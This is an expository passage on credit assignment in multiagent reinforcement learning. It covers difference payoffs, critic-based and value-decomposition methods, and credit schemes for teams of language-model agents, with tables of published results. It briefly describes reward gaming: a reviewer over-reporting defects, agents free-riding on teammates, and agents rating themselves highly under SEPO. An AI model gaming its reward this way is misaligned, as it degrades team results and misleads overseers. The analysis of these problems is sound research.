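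The difference payoff did less well in a similar experiment in *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016), which applied the same formula to 100 tourists on a beach with six sections. Each tourist chooses five times per episode whether to stay or move to a neighbouring section. The highest possible G is 11.04, reached when five sections have six tourists each and the other has 70. Over 30 runs, the difference payoff beat both the team payoff and a local payoff equal to the value of the tourist's own section, but it never reached the highest G.

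A payoff based on groups of sections did better than the difference payoff. A tourist in an uncrowded section receives that section's value, while one in an overcrowded section receives a penalty that depends on attendance across a group of sections. All the groupings that Malialis and colleagues tried in this comparison beat the difference payoff, although some did better than others. They also tested the method with up to 1,000 agents.

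One likely reason is the size of the penalty. As in the bar, a tourist who leaves the crowd for a section with six visitors loses only 0.027 under the difference payoff. Suppose instead that the crowded section is its own group, and the tourist moves into a pair of sections that already holds 12 people. The tourist's grouped payoff drops from about 0 to −4.4, which is much easier to notice.

The grouped payoff is not aligned with G. For a tourist choosing between a section with two others and one with four, the payoff is 1.82 for the emptier section and 2.17 for the fuller one, although the first choice raises G by 0.39 and the second by only 0.12. This conflict probably does little harm with 100 tourists, because sections are seldom that empty. A designer who knows which states the agents will reach can sometimes gain more from a strong signal in those states than from exact alignment everywhere.

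### More agents on the token grid

Tumer and colleagues compared payoffs in teams of 10 to 100 token-collecting agents. The selfish and team payoffs gave poor results even with ten agents. Only the agents with a difference payoff kept working well together as the team grew.

The test with 100 agents had almost the same density as the one with ten, about one agent for every ten squares, which is a good way to separate the effect of team size from that of crowding. But each agent in the larger test made 32 moves per episode instead of ten. Together, the agents made about three moves per square, compared with one in the small test, so they had more chances to take each other's tokens. This extra competition may explain some of the decline with the selfish payoff.

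Each agent knew its position but not which tokens the others had already taken. The difference payoff produced impressive results under these conditions, but the tokens were arranged the same way in every episode. The experiment therefore shows that the agents can learn to divide up a familiar grid, but does not test whether they can coordinate on a new one.

### Routing packets

Wolpert and Tumer's routing experiments used four small networks, with 5 to 18 routers. Packets enter in waves, and G is the negative of their total cost, which rises with the load on each router. For each destination, a router's learning agent takes each possible choice, finds the past situation most similar to the one that choice would create, and looks up the difference payoff recorded there. It then picks the choice with the highest payoff. The agents' first records come from a period of shortest-path routing.

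Wolpert and Tumer compared these agents with shortest-path routers that knew the load on every router. They tested each network with and without extra links to see whether the links would cause Braess's paradox. The table gives the average cost per packet over 20 runs for some of the traffic levels.

| Network and traffic at its sources | Shortest path, without extra links | Shortest path, with extra links | Difference payoff, without extra links | Difference payoff, with extra links |
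|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootes (2, 1) | 8.07 | 10.40 | 8.07 | 7.88 |
| Hex (4) | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |
| Butterfly (3, 2, 1) | 81.8 | 99.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Ray (2, 2) | 143.6 | 124.4 | 143.7 | 126.9 |
| Ray (4, 4) | 165.4 | 197.7 | 166.0 | 165.6 |

The extra links raised the cost of shortest-path routing in 18 of the 26 combinations of network, cost function and traffic. With the difference payoff, they raised the cost in only five, by at most 7.5 per cent. With the extra links in place, the difference payoff gave a lower cost than shortest-path routing in 20 combinations, the same cost in four and a slightly higher cost in two.

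The first row of the table gives Wolpert and Tumer's headline gap of 32 per cent, but their results include a larger gap on the Bootes network. With one packet at each source, shortest-path routing had a cost of 8.35, 41 per cent higher than the difference payoff's 5.93. Tumer and colleagues also mention a threefold improvement in an earlier routing study.

These comparisons depend on a setting that Wolpert and Tumer call steering. Their learning agents were crude and did not explore by themselves. To imitate a better learner, the simulation sometimes replaced an agent's choice with the best one for its payoff, calculated exactly from full knowledge of all loads. The main results used a steering setting of 0.5, so roughly half of the choices came from this calculation. Wolpert and Tumer stress that their agents had less information than the shortest-path routers, but this is true only of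 the choices the agents made themselves.

Without steering, the learning agents did about as well as shortest-path routing on the Hex network and worse on the Ray network, where many routers have several options. On the other two networks, they needed very little steering. The main results are therefore good evidence that the difference payoff gives routers the right goal, but much weaker evidence that a simple learner can achieve it in a large network.

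### Tests with newer learners

The agents in the early experiments were very simple. A bar agent stored seven estimates, and a routing agent copied its most similar past case. Many current methods learn to predict the return from the current state and subtract this prediction, which removes some of the noise in a team payoff. The early experiments can't show whether a difference payoff still helps such learners. They also provide little evidence about systems where the designer can't calculate G exactly for actions the agents did not take.

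In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) tested the first of these questions with MAPPO, a standard current method. The agents are four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft, which fight a simulated fire on a 64-by-64 grid. At each step, an agent chooses one of 20 combinations of a movement and a firefighting action. The simulator can replay a step without one agent's firefighting while keeping the randomness in the fire's spread the same. The agent's difference payoff is the amount of burning it prevented in that step.

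Moghaddasi trained agents with each payoff from eight random starting points. The final burn score, which measures how long the cells of the grid burned, was 26.6 per cent with the team payoff and 20.9 per cent with the difference payoff. The difference payoff did better in all eight comparisons. If the two payoffs were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The difference payoff also did better all eight times than a local payoff that counted the cells an agent treated on or next to the fire. It still did better than the team payoff after changes to the rules for water and firebreaks, and with both changes the gap grew to about ten percentage points.

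The wildfire payoff worked even though it leaves out part of each agent's effect set. For example, an aircraft can't drop water next to a ground crew, so a crew may block a useful drop by moving. The replay keeps all movements and blocked drops unchanged, so the crew isn't penalized for blocking the drop. The result supports Wolpert and Tumer's view that a difference payoff can be useful without perfect alignment, at least when the missing effects are not too important.

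The difference payoff also did better than the team payoff in a smaller study of cooperating drones, *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Agents trained on it learned faster and achieved better final results, in teams of both two and four. The advantage was larger with four agents, whose result was 94.75 per cent as good as a solution computed with prior knowledge of the targets. These teams are too small to show how the gap would grow with dozens of agents.

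Selfish payoffs can also be the best choice. In the ordinary version of Le and Ta's foraging games, agents with local rewards consistently did better than agents with the global reward, which was especially hard to learn from on a larger grid, where food was sparse. When Le and Ta changed the rules so that the winner took the whole reward, agents with local rewards failed to learn in two of three scenarios. The agents used current learning methods, so better learners don't remove the need to check alignment again when the rules change.

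Calculating what would happen without an agent does not always help. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, the shared reward gave better results than the payoff calculated by removing one regional agent's findings. Removing them puts the report-writing agent in an unfamiliar situation. A designer can check for this problem before training by testing whether the system still works normally when one agent is absent.

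Difference payoffs have a further limitation when a task needs several agents at once. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) still uses the rover task as a benchmark, but in a version where each point of interest counts only if a minimum number of rovers observe it together. If a point needs three rovers, the first two to arrive leave G unchanged, so an exactly aligned payoff can't reward either of them for arriving.

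Moghaddasi describes one remedy, D++, which adds imagined copies of an agent and measures how G would change. With two imagined copies, the first rover gets credit for reaching the point, although it achieves nothing there alone. This payoff is no longer exactly aligned, but it can lead the rovers towards states where they can raise G together.

### Warning signs during training

A fall in G while agents get better at their own payoffs suggests poor alignment, while slow progress that gets slower as the team grows suggests poor learnability. The experiments also suggest other signs, but each needs a further check because different faults can look alike.

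| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose well by their own payoffs, but G falls or stays low | Poor alignment | Change one agent's action at a time in states from late in training, and compare its payoff with G |
| G rises slowly, and more slowly in larger teams | Poor learnability | Train teams of different sizes with the same density and episode length |
| Training works only with a narrow range of exploration settings | Poor learnability | Give each payoff its own best setting before comparing them |
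| G stops rising, and no agent can improve it alone | A state that only a joint change can improve | Change the actions of two or more agents together |
| Most changes by one agent leave G the same | A task that needs several agents at once | Add further agents to the same task and see whether G rises |

Poor alignment may not show in a graph of the agents' average payoff. In the bar, equal shares always add up to G, so the average payoff falls whenever G does. The designer has to look at individual agents' choices instead. When 24 agents attend every night, each agent's choice is the best of its seven options by its own payoff and the worst by G. On the scale of intelligence introduced earlier, the agent scores 1 by its payoff and one seventh by the world utility.

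A designer can also mistake aligned payoffs for misaligned ones, because an aligned payoff can rise while G falls if several agents change at once. Suppose two rovers observe the same point worth 10, each from 5 units away. G is 0.4, and both difference payoffs are 0 because either rover could leave without lowering G. In the next episode, one rover drives far away and the other observes the point from 6 units. G falls to 0.28, but the remaining rover's difference payoff rises from 0 to about 0.28. The designer should therefore check any suspected misalignment by changing one agent at a time.

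The result of a test also depends on how long the agents have trained. On the token grid, a designer who stopped at the first fall in G would have rejected both the selfish and the team payoff, although the team-payoff agents later recovered. Comparing teams of different sizes is not enough by itself to distinguish poor learnability from poor alignment, since the selfish agents also did worse as their number grew. If longer training keeps raising G, the main problem is probably learnability. If G levels off at a low value, the designer should test alignment in the states where the agents have settled.

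## Estimating payoffs when the world utility cannot be recomputed

To compute an exact difference payoff, a designer needs to know the other agents' actions and be able to calculate G both for what happened and for what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. In the bar experiment, a short formula and the attendance figures are enough. In other systems, a simulator may produce G without a formula, an agent may see only its surroundings, or the system may run in the real world, where nobody can repeat a moment with one action changed.

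If only the formula for the world utility is missing, the designer can rerun the simulator without the agent's action. The simulator must be able to return to any saved moment, and both runs need the same random events. In Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator, treating a cell can never increase burning, so an agent's payoff for a single step can't be negative. When the two runs used different random draws, 47 per cent of the payoffs came out negative, and their variance was 934 times as high. Teams of language-model agents are easier to replay, because the text written so far determines their state.

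### When an agent sees only part of the system

Suppose each agent has to compute its own payoff from what it observes. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, describe two ways to do this. Write o for everything the agent observes, including its own action, and o₋ for the same observation with the agent removed. The truncated difference payoff treats everything unseen as absent:

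T = G(o) − G(o₋)

The estimated difference payoff averages over what the agent can't see:

E = E[G | o] − E[G without the agent | o]

Neither payoff is exactly aligned with G. In the bar example, a night with y visitors is worth y·exp(−y/6). Suppose an agent can see only some of the other visitors.

| Night | Other visitors the agent sees | Other visitors present | Truncated payoff for attending | True difference payoff |
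|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 12 | 0.39 | −0.13 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The truncated payoff is higher for Monday, although attending on Monday lowers G and attending on Tuesday raises it. An agent that knows it usually sees one Monday visitor in six can estimate that 12 others attend that day, and so choose Tuesday.

An estimate can still be wrong on a particular night. Suppose the number of unseen visitors on Monday is equally likely to be 0 or 20. The estimated payoff for Monday is 0.16, which is higher than Tuesday's 0.12. But when the 20 visitors are there, choosing Monday lowers G by 0.06. With a correct estimate, the agent does as well on average as its information allows, but its payoff and G can still move in opposite directions in individual cases.

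Agogino and Tumer expect the estimated payoff to be more nearly aligned, since the expected value of G is usually closer to G than a value calculated by ignoring everything unseen. The truncated payoff can be more learnable because fewer agents affect it. The short-sighted payoff that beat the full difference payoff in one of the rover tests was truncated in this way.

### Training with a central critic

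Agents need payoffs only while they learn. If they train in a simulator or a laboratory, the designer can use information that the agents won't have later. A common approach is to train a central critic, a neural network that estimates the team's future return from the state of the whole system and, in many versions, all the agents' actions. The designer uses these estimates to improve each agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. After training, the designer discards the critic, and each agent acts on its own observations.

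Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, used a central critic to build COMA, the best-known estimated difference payoff. Write Q(s, a, r) for the critic's estimate of the return when the system is in state s, the agent takes action a and the others take r. Write π(a′) for the probability that the agent takes action a′. Its payoff, which they call an advantage, is

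A(a, r) = Q(s, a, r) − Σ π(a′) · Q(s, a′, r)

This is the difference payoff with an average baseline, G(a, r) − m(r), with the critic's estimate in place of G. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes it as a difference computed from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. Foerster and colleagues note that earlier researchers had also used learned estimates of difference payoffs, but still had to choose a default action to clamp to.

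Averaging over all of an agent's actions requires little computation here, because the critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each of the agent's own actions. With eight agents and 20 actions each, the critic needs 20 outputs, whereas a network with one output for every joint action would need about 26 billion.

COMA also avoids the self-consistency problem of average baselines, because in a policy gradient any baseline b(r) has no effect on the expected update:

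Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) · b(r) = b(r) · ∇Σ π(a) = b(r) · ∇1 = 0

The proof works even if the baseline is badly wrong, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit and sees only a limited area around it. They could not replay moments of the game to calculate exact difference payoffs. The table gives the percentage of battles won at the end of training, averaged over 35 runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

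| Agents' units | Separate critic for each agent (better of two versions) | Central critic, baseline from the state alone | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 ± 6 | 83 ± 5 | 87 ± 3 |
| 5 marines | 63 ± 2 | 71 ± 9 | 81 ± 5 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 ± 5 | 76 ± 1 | 82 ± 3 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 ± 9 | 39 ± 5 | 47 ± 5 |

Centralizing the critic produced most of the gain over separate critics. The counterfactual baseline added between 4 and 10 percentage points, and some of the intervals overlap. The test used at most five agents, so it couldn't show whether the baseline helps more in larger teams, as the theory of learnability would suggest.

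### How critic error breaks alignment

Suppose the critic's estimate is G(a, r) + e(a, r), where e is its error. If the agent switches from a′ to a, the baseline cancels and its payoff changes by

[G(a, r) − G(a′, r)] + [e(a, r) − e(a′, r)]

An estimation error that is the same for all of an agent's actions does not change their ranking. But if the errors for two actions differ by more than the actions' true values do, the estimated payoffs may rank them in the wrong order.

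In a large system, even an accurate critic can make errors of this size. In the road network, the helpful switch saves 34.99 driver-minutes, while other drivers' exploration makes total driving time vary by about 427 driver-minutes from day to day. A critic that explains 95 per cent of this variance still has a typical error of about 95 driver-minutes, nearly three times the saving from the switch. Whether this error does any harm depends on how much of it is common to both routes, which the 95 per cent figure doesn't measure.

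Moghaddasi measured the problem in the wildfire simulator. A COMA-style critic predicts the return for each of an agent's 20 actions, but training supplies a return only for the action the agent took. Moghaddasi saved moments from trained teams' episodes, tried each of one agent's actions at those moments, and ran the episode to its end 16 times per action, with the same random events for all 20 actions. The average returns from these replays served as a reference for the critic's credit.

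Four critics explained 91 to 95 per cent of the variance in returns, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large. It was 20 to 42 times too large in a test that used earlier moments in the episode and 64 replays per action. These ratios probably understate the error, because noise in the replays can only inflate the reference credit computed from them. Each critic was tested on 64 cases. In 19 to 47 of them, depending on the critic, all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, but the critic still gave them different credit.

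How the credit ranks actions matters more than its size, because the learning algorithm rescales payoffs before using them. Moghaddasi could not check the ranking directly, since even 256 replays per action left too much noise, but there is indirect evidence that it was poor. Each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, which have very different effects on a fire, and the critics had done the same before any training.

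Agents trained on this learned credit ended with a burn score of 27.0 per cent, no better than agents with the team payoff (26.6 per cent) and much worse than those with the exact difference payoff. Half of the policies trained on learned credit had stopped changing because a limit on the network's outputs blocked further learning. Removing the limit did not help (27.3 per cent). According to Moghaddasi, *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* had already found that exact difference payoffs outperform COMA, and the wildfire test repeats that result using the same basic learning algorithm throughout.

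### Splitting the team's value among the agents

Another family of methods, value decomposition, learns a value function for each agent and combines these functions into an estimate of the team's return. The designer trains all the functions together on the shared reward, and each agent then takes the action with the highest value under its own function. This works if the individually best actions are also jointly best. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls this condition Individual-Global-Max.

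The simplest version is VDN, short for value decomposition networks, which estimates the team's value as a plain sum:

Q_team = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

Here oᵢ is what agent i has observed and aᵢ is its action. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe QMIX, which replaces the sum with a more flexible function f:

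Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent

The slope condition is enough to make individually best actions jointly best. If we start from any joint action and replace the agents' actions one at a time with their individually best ones, each replacement raises one Qᵢ or leaves it the same, so it can't lower f. The final joint action is therefore at least as good as the first.

QMIX computes f with a mixing network whose weights can't be negative. A second network sets these weights from the full state, so the mix can change with the state. The designer needs both networks only during training.

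A two-step game shows how QMIX's extra flexibility can help. Agent 1 first chooses which of two games both agents will play. One always gives a reward of 7. The other gives 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Rashid and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX on 5,000 episodes of random play. VDN adds the agents' individual values, and no such sum can match the second game's rewards. It valued that game's best outcome at 6.51, so agent 1 chose the first game. QMIX learned the correct value of 8, so agent 1 chose the second.

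### A game that neither method can represent

Neither method can represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same moment. In the earlier game with A and B, for example, each agent does best by matching the other. If agent 1's value is higher for A than for B, then f must be at least as high for (A, B) as for (B, B), although the true values are 0 for (A, B) and 5 for (B, B). If agent 1's value is higher for B, the same problem arises when agent 2 chooses A.

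The methods therefore use the closest fit they can find, which depends on how the agents behave. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Weighted QMIX* that each joint action counts in the fit in proportion to how often the agents took it. The table gives the values with the smallest squared error, first when both agents choose at random and then when each chooses A in only 5 per cent of rounds.

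| Joint choice | G | VDN, random choices | QMIX, random choices | VDN, mostly B | QMIX, mostly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 10 | 6.25 | 10 | −3.54 | 0.26 |
| (A, B) or (B, A) | 0 | 3.75 | 1.67 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| (B, B) | 5 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 4.96 | 5 |

When the agents choose at random, both methods get some values wrong but still pick (A, A). When the agents mostly choose B, both methods greatly underestimate the value of (A, A) and pick (B, B), the same poor equilibrium where agents with aligned payoffs get stuck. VDN picks (A, A) only if the agents choose A more than a third of the time, the same threshold as for agents that learn directly from the team payoff. For QMIX, the threshold is about 26 per cent.

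*Weighted QMIX* reduces this problem by giving less weight to joint actions that the current fit does not underestimate. It includes a proof that the fit then yields the right joint action if the lower weight is small enough. The method also has to train a second critic, without the slope condition, to identify which values are too low.

The paper's illustration contains an error. In a game from Son and colleagues, two agents choose among three actions, and G is 8 if both choose the first, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The fit that Rashid and colleagues give as QMIX's best values the first outcome at −12 and all the others correctly, for a total squared error of 400. But a fit with 8 for the first outcome and −6 for all the others has an error of only 288, and it gives the right joint action the highest value. If each agent has a fourth action that works like the second and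 third, the best fit no longer does this, so the general point is correct. Son and colleagues found that neither VDN nor QMIX solved their matrix game in training. This can happen even when a better fit exists, because gradual learning can stop at a poor one.

QTRAN learns an unrestricted estimate of the team's value and a separate sum of individual values. It adds a correction to the sum for what the agents can't see. It trains the corrected sum to equal the estimate at the joint action with the highest sum, and not to fall below the estimate at any other joint action. This covers every task in which individually best actions can be jointly best, but the training is difficult. In Rashid and colleagues' tests on fairly easy StarCraft battles, QTRAN barely beat independent learners.

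*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baisero, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a thin "fixing" layer to existing decomposition methods so that they can represent every value function that satisfies the Individual-Global-Max condition. Baisero, Liu and colleagues consider QPLEX, an earlier method that can represent the same functions, unnecessarily complex. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of decomposition as a trade-off between expressiveness, stability and decentralised execution, with no single way of mixing that solves every task.

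Partial observation can also cause errors that a better mixing function can't fix. If an agent can't distinguish two states in which different actions are best, its value function ranks the actions the same way in both, so the ranking must be wrong in at least one of them.

### Adding learnability to the training signal

Kim and colleagues argue that QMIX and similar methods ensure alignment but don't explicitly consider learnability, which limits them in complex tasks with many agents. The criticism applies to training, when the only signal is the error in one team value, which reflects every agent's behaviour. After training, a QMIX agent's value depends only on its own observations and actions, so other agents' current actions don't affect it.

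Their method, DISSC, builds an estimated difference payoff from a learned description of the situation. A network turns an agent's observations into a list of features φ, chosen so that a weighted sum φ·w predicts the team's reward. A second network predicts ψ, the discounted total of each feature over the future, so that ψ·w predicts the team's return. For each feature, the method also learns a number β between 0 and 1, which is high if the feature mainly reflects the agent's own contribution. The agent's payoff is

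Vᵢ = V − Σ (1 − βₖ) · ψₖ · wₖ

where V is a central critic's estimate of the team's return and the sum runs over the features k. For example, suppose V is 9, with 4 coming from an enemy close to the agent and 5 from one far away. If β is 1 for the near enemy and 0.2 for the far one, the baseline is 0.8 · 5 = 4 and the payoff is 5.

Every β starts at 1, so the baseline is 0 and the agent's initial payoff is the team's estimated value. Training then adjusts β so the payoff responds more to changes in the agent's own features and less to changes in the others. Kim and colleagues call this payoff the "estimated difference utility", but their average is over the agent's own actions, whereas Agogino and Tumer's is over what the agent can't see.

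Alignment is only approximate, because the baseline uses the agent's own observations and the agent can change what it observes next. In a capture-the-flag game, learnability rose during training while measured alignment fell slightly. The measurement used an all-pairs formula, which can misjudge alignment.

| Test | Size of the learning team | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 3 | Most methods solved it, and DISSC learned more slowly than some |
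| Easy StarCraft battles | 5 or 8 | DISSC matched the other methods |
| StarCraft, 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 2 | Only DISSC, QMIX and Weighted QMIX won a meaningful share, and DISSC learned fastest |
| Larger StarCraft battles | 10 or 27 | Only DISSC solved them |
| Capture the flag | 5 or 7 | DISSC did best, independent learners came next, and QMIX and Weighted QMIX did worst |

DISSC's advantage was greatest in the largest teams, which fits the argument. But DISSC also differs from QMIX in its learning algorithm and has a simpler central critic, and these differences may have contributed. Kim and colleagues suggest that in capture the flag, agents trained with the two QMIX methods explored too little and settled on staying in their own territory, an explanation that has little to do with learnability. Their cleanest evidence comes from removing β and keeping the rest of the method,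 which made training less stable, as they had predicted. The StarCraft and capture-the-flag results come from only five runs each.

### How these methods compare with simpler learners

When Rashid and colleagues introduced their set of 14 StarCraft battles, QMIX had the highest average win rate, and VDN and even independent learners also did much better than COMA. For several years, researchers tested new methods mainly on these battles. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues compared 11 methods on a wider range of purely cooperative tasks, training every method for the same number of steps on a given task.

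The two simpler methods, MAPPO and MAA2C, train every agent on the shared reward. They use a central critic only to predict the return from the current state, without working out how much each agent contributed. The table gives average returns over five runs for some of the tasks, and higher is better.

| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | COMA | MAPPO | MAA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 2 agents on a 12-by-12 grid | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
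| Foraging, 8 agents on a 25-by-25 grid | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Covering landmarks, 4 agents | −1,278 | −767 | −1,177 | −971 | −1,190 |
| Covering landmarks, 8 agents | −6,414 | −13,260 | −6,249 | −5,926 | −5,962 |
| Cooperative Pong, 2 agents | 199.6 | 197.8 | 1.1 | 13.2 | −0.3 |

Value decomposition did well in several small teams and poorly in large ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that it tends to settle on worse policies as the number of agents grows. COMA was among the weakest methods overall. The simpler learners also took less computing time on most tasks. On the foraging tasks, MAA2C and MAPPO trained in one to two hours on average, while QMIX took eight hours and QPLEX took 13.

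These results don't isolate the effect of team size, because the larger foraging teams also had larger grids and more food to find. The researchers also used published or default settings without tuning each method for each task. And the simpler learners can fail completely where value decomposition succeeds, as they did in Pong. But the benchmark undermines the assumption that a learned division of credit is better than a shared reward with a good learner.

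If the simulator can return to a saved moment, the wildfire results favour calculating the payoff by replay over learning it. Moghaddasi also tried combining the two methods by training the critic on replays of actions that the agents had not taken. With single-step replays, the burn score was 26.9 per cent, still no better than with the team payoff. Replays over several steps have not been tested, but they might give the critic more useful examples, because a firebreak often saves nothing until the fire reaches it.

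## Giving credit in teams of language-model agents

In a typical team of language-model agents, each agent reads the earlier messages and then writes its own. For a maths problem, a planner might outline the solution, a solver carry it out, and a verifier check the result. The team then gets one score, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent's action is a whole message, so the same action almost never occurs twice.

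The simplest payoff for each agent is the team's score. MAGRPO, a common training method, runs the team several times on the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each run's score, and assigns the result to every message in that run. This payoff is aligned with the world utility, but it is a poor measure of any one message's contribution. If a solver makes an arithmetic mistake after a good plan, the plan gets the same low payoff as the mistake.

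Rewarding agents for their own part of the work makes learning easier but can hurt the team's result. Suppose the designer rewards a reviewer for each defect it reports. The reviewer can quickly learn to report more defects, but it will also report defects in correct solutions, and the next agent may then make a correct answer wrong by trying to fix it.

### A solver with and without a helper

Suppose a solver answers 60 per cent of questions correctly alone and 80 per cent after reading a helper's message. Under the shared score, both agents have an average payoff of 0.8. A difference payoff that removes the helper subtracts the score the solver would have got alone, so the helper's average payoff is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

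The helper has to learn which of its messages are better. Suppose half of them are useful and half are vague.

| Helper's message | Solver is right | Helper's average payoff, shared score | Helper's average payoff, difference payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 90% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Vague | 70% | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The useful message scores 0.2 higher under both payoffs, because the baseline does not depend on what the helper wrote. The difference payoff also shows whether a message helped at all. A misleading message that left the solver right only half the time would receive 0.5 under the shared score but −0.1 under the difference payoff.

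A single comparison is noisy, however. If the solver tries a question once with the helper and once alone, the helper's payoff is 1 in 32 per cent of cases, 0 in 56 per cent and −1 in 12 per cent. The variance of this payoff is 0.40, compared with 0.16 for the shared score, so the helper needs about 2.5 times as many runs to distinguish better messages from worse ones. Averaging many solo attempts at the same question removes the extra noise but only brings the variance back to 0.16.

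The baseline is more useful when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the solver gets the easy half right with or without help. On the hard half it is right 20 per cent of the time alone and 60 per cent with help, so the averages are still 60 and 80 per cent. Under the shared score, the helper earns an average of 1.0 on easy questions, where it contributes nothing, and 0.6 on hard ones, where it triples the solver's success rate. Under the difference payoff, it earns an average of 0 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones.

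### Free-riding and CCPO

An agent free-rides when it gets a good payoff from its teammates' work while contributing little, as the helper does on the easy questions. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* tries to prevent this with a method called CCPO, which it tests on teams of one helper and one solver. The team answers each question several times, and the solver also answers it the same number of times without seeing any helper message. The helper's credit for one run is

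helper's credit = R_team − R_alone

where each R is the score of one answer. This is much cheaper than scoring every possible subset of a team, because it needs only one extra answer per run.

The solver needs a different payoff, since removing it would leave no answer to score. CCPO uses a blend:

solver's payoff = w · z_team + (1 − w) · z_alone

Here z is a score measured in standard deviations from its running average. The weight is w = 1/(1 + exp(−μ/σ)), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the helper's recent credit. In the example, μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.63, so w is 0.58. The blend makes the solver rely less on a helper that has not been useful.

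The blended payoff is not aligned with the team's score. Suppose a change makes the solver 10 percentage points better alone and 5 points worse with the helper. With w at 0.58 and the running averages held fixed, the solver's average payoff rises slightly, although the team gets worse.

The helper's payoff has a different weakness. Before each update, CCPO subtracts the average credit of all runs on the same question. Ignoring a step that limits extreme values, what remains for run j is

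(R_team,j − average R_team) − (R_alone,j − average R_alone)

The first bracket is the shared score after the same subtraction. The second does not depend on the helper's message, so it mostly adds noise. Subtracting the group's average already removes much of the reward for free-riding, because every run scores 1 on the easy questions and the helper's shared payoff becomes 0. The solo answers should therefore matter more in training methods that don't compare runs on the same question.

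The gains in the tests were small. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The last column shows how the CCPO-trained solver scored without the helper.

| Model | Shared score | CCPO | CCPO, helper removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
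| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.0 | 79.4 | – |

Across all five maths benchmarks, CCPO beat the shared score in 13 of the 18 comparisons with this training setup. But each result comes from a single training run, and an accuracy near 77 per cent on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points. CCPO also used more computation. In two of the three models tested without the helper, the solver alone did slightly better than the whole team trained on the shared score. Much of the gain for those models may therefore come from a better solver rather than better teamwork. With another model and a different training algorithm, CCPO scored 84.4 per cent on MATH500, compared with 87.0 per cent for the shared score.

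A companion method, SEPO, lets the agents rate themselves and each other. An agent could raise its own reward by rating itself highly without helping, so SEPO limits how much the ratings can change the reward. A right answer receives a reward between 0.8 and 1.2 and a wrong one between −1.2 and −0.8, so no set of ratings can give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. With two different models in the team, SEPO scored 87.4 per cent on MATH500, compared with 87.0 for CCPO and 87.2 for the shared score.

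### Rerunning the conversation with C3

Instead of removing an agent, a designer can replace one of its messages with another that it might have written. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, do this with a method called C3. It goes back to the moment before a message and samples several alternative messages from the same agent. The later agents then finish the run several times after each alternative. Write n for the number of alternatives, c for the number of continuations of each one, and Q_j for the average final score after message j. The credit for message j is

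A_j = Q_j − (average of Q over the other n − 1 messages)

The subtracted average does not depend on message j, so this is a difference payoff whose baseline is a sampled average. Later agents respond separately to each alternative message, so the credit includes an agent's influence on its teammates. They also always read a normal message, whereas removing a message puts them in an unfamiliar situation. Chen and colleagues prove that the error from removing a message shifts the credit of every message at that point by the same amount. This doesn't change the ranking of one agent's messages, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

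The credit is unbiased if the recorded text contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. If a tool behaves randomly, C3 can sample its result again, which adds noise but no bias. The credit can be biased if something outside the record has changed, for example if an agent has deleted a file that the rerun does not restore.

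Exact credit can still be noisy. Suppose C3 samples one useful and one vague message from the helper in the example and runs the solver four times after each. The useful message gets the higher average score 60 per cent of the time, the two tie 29 per cent of the time, and the vague message scores higher 11 per cent of the time.

The solver benefits too. C3 compares four of its answers that follow the same helper message, so the quality of that message cancels out. With MAGRPO, each answer in the group follows a different helper message, so part of the solver's payoff depends on which message it happened to get.

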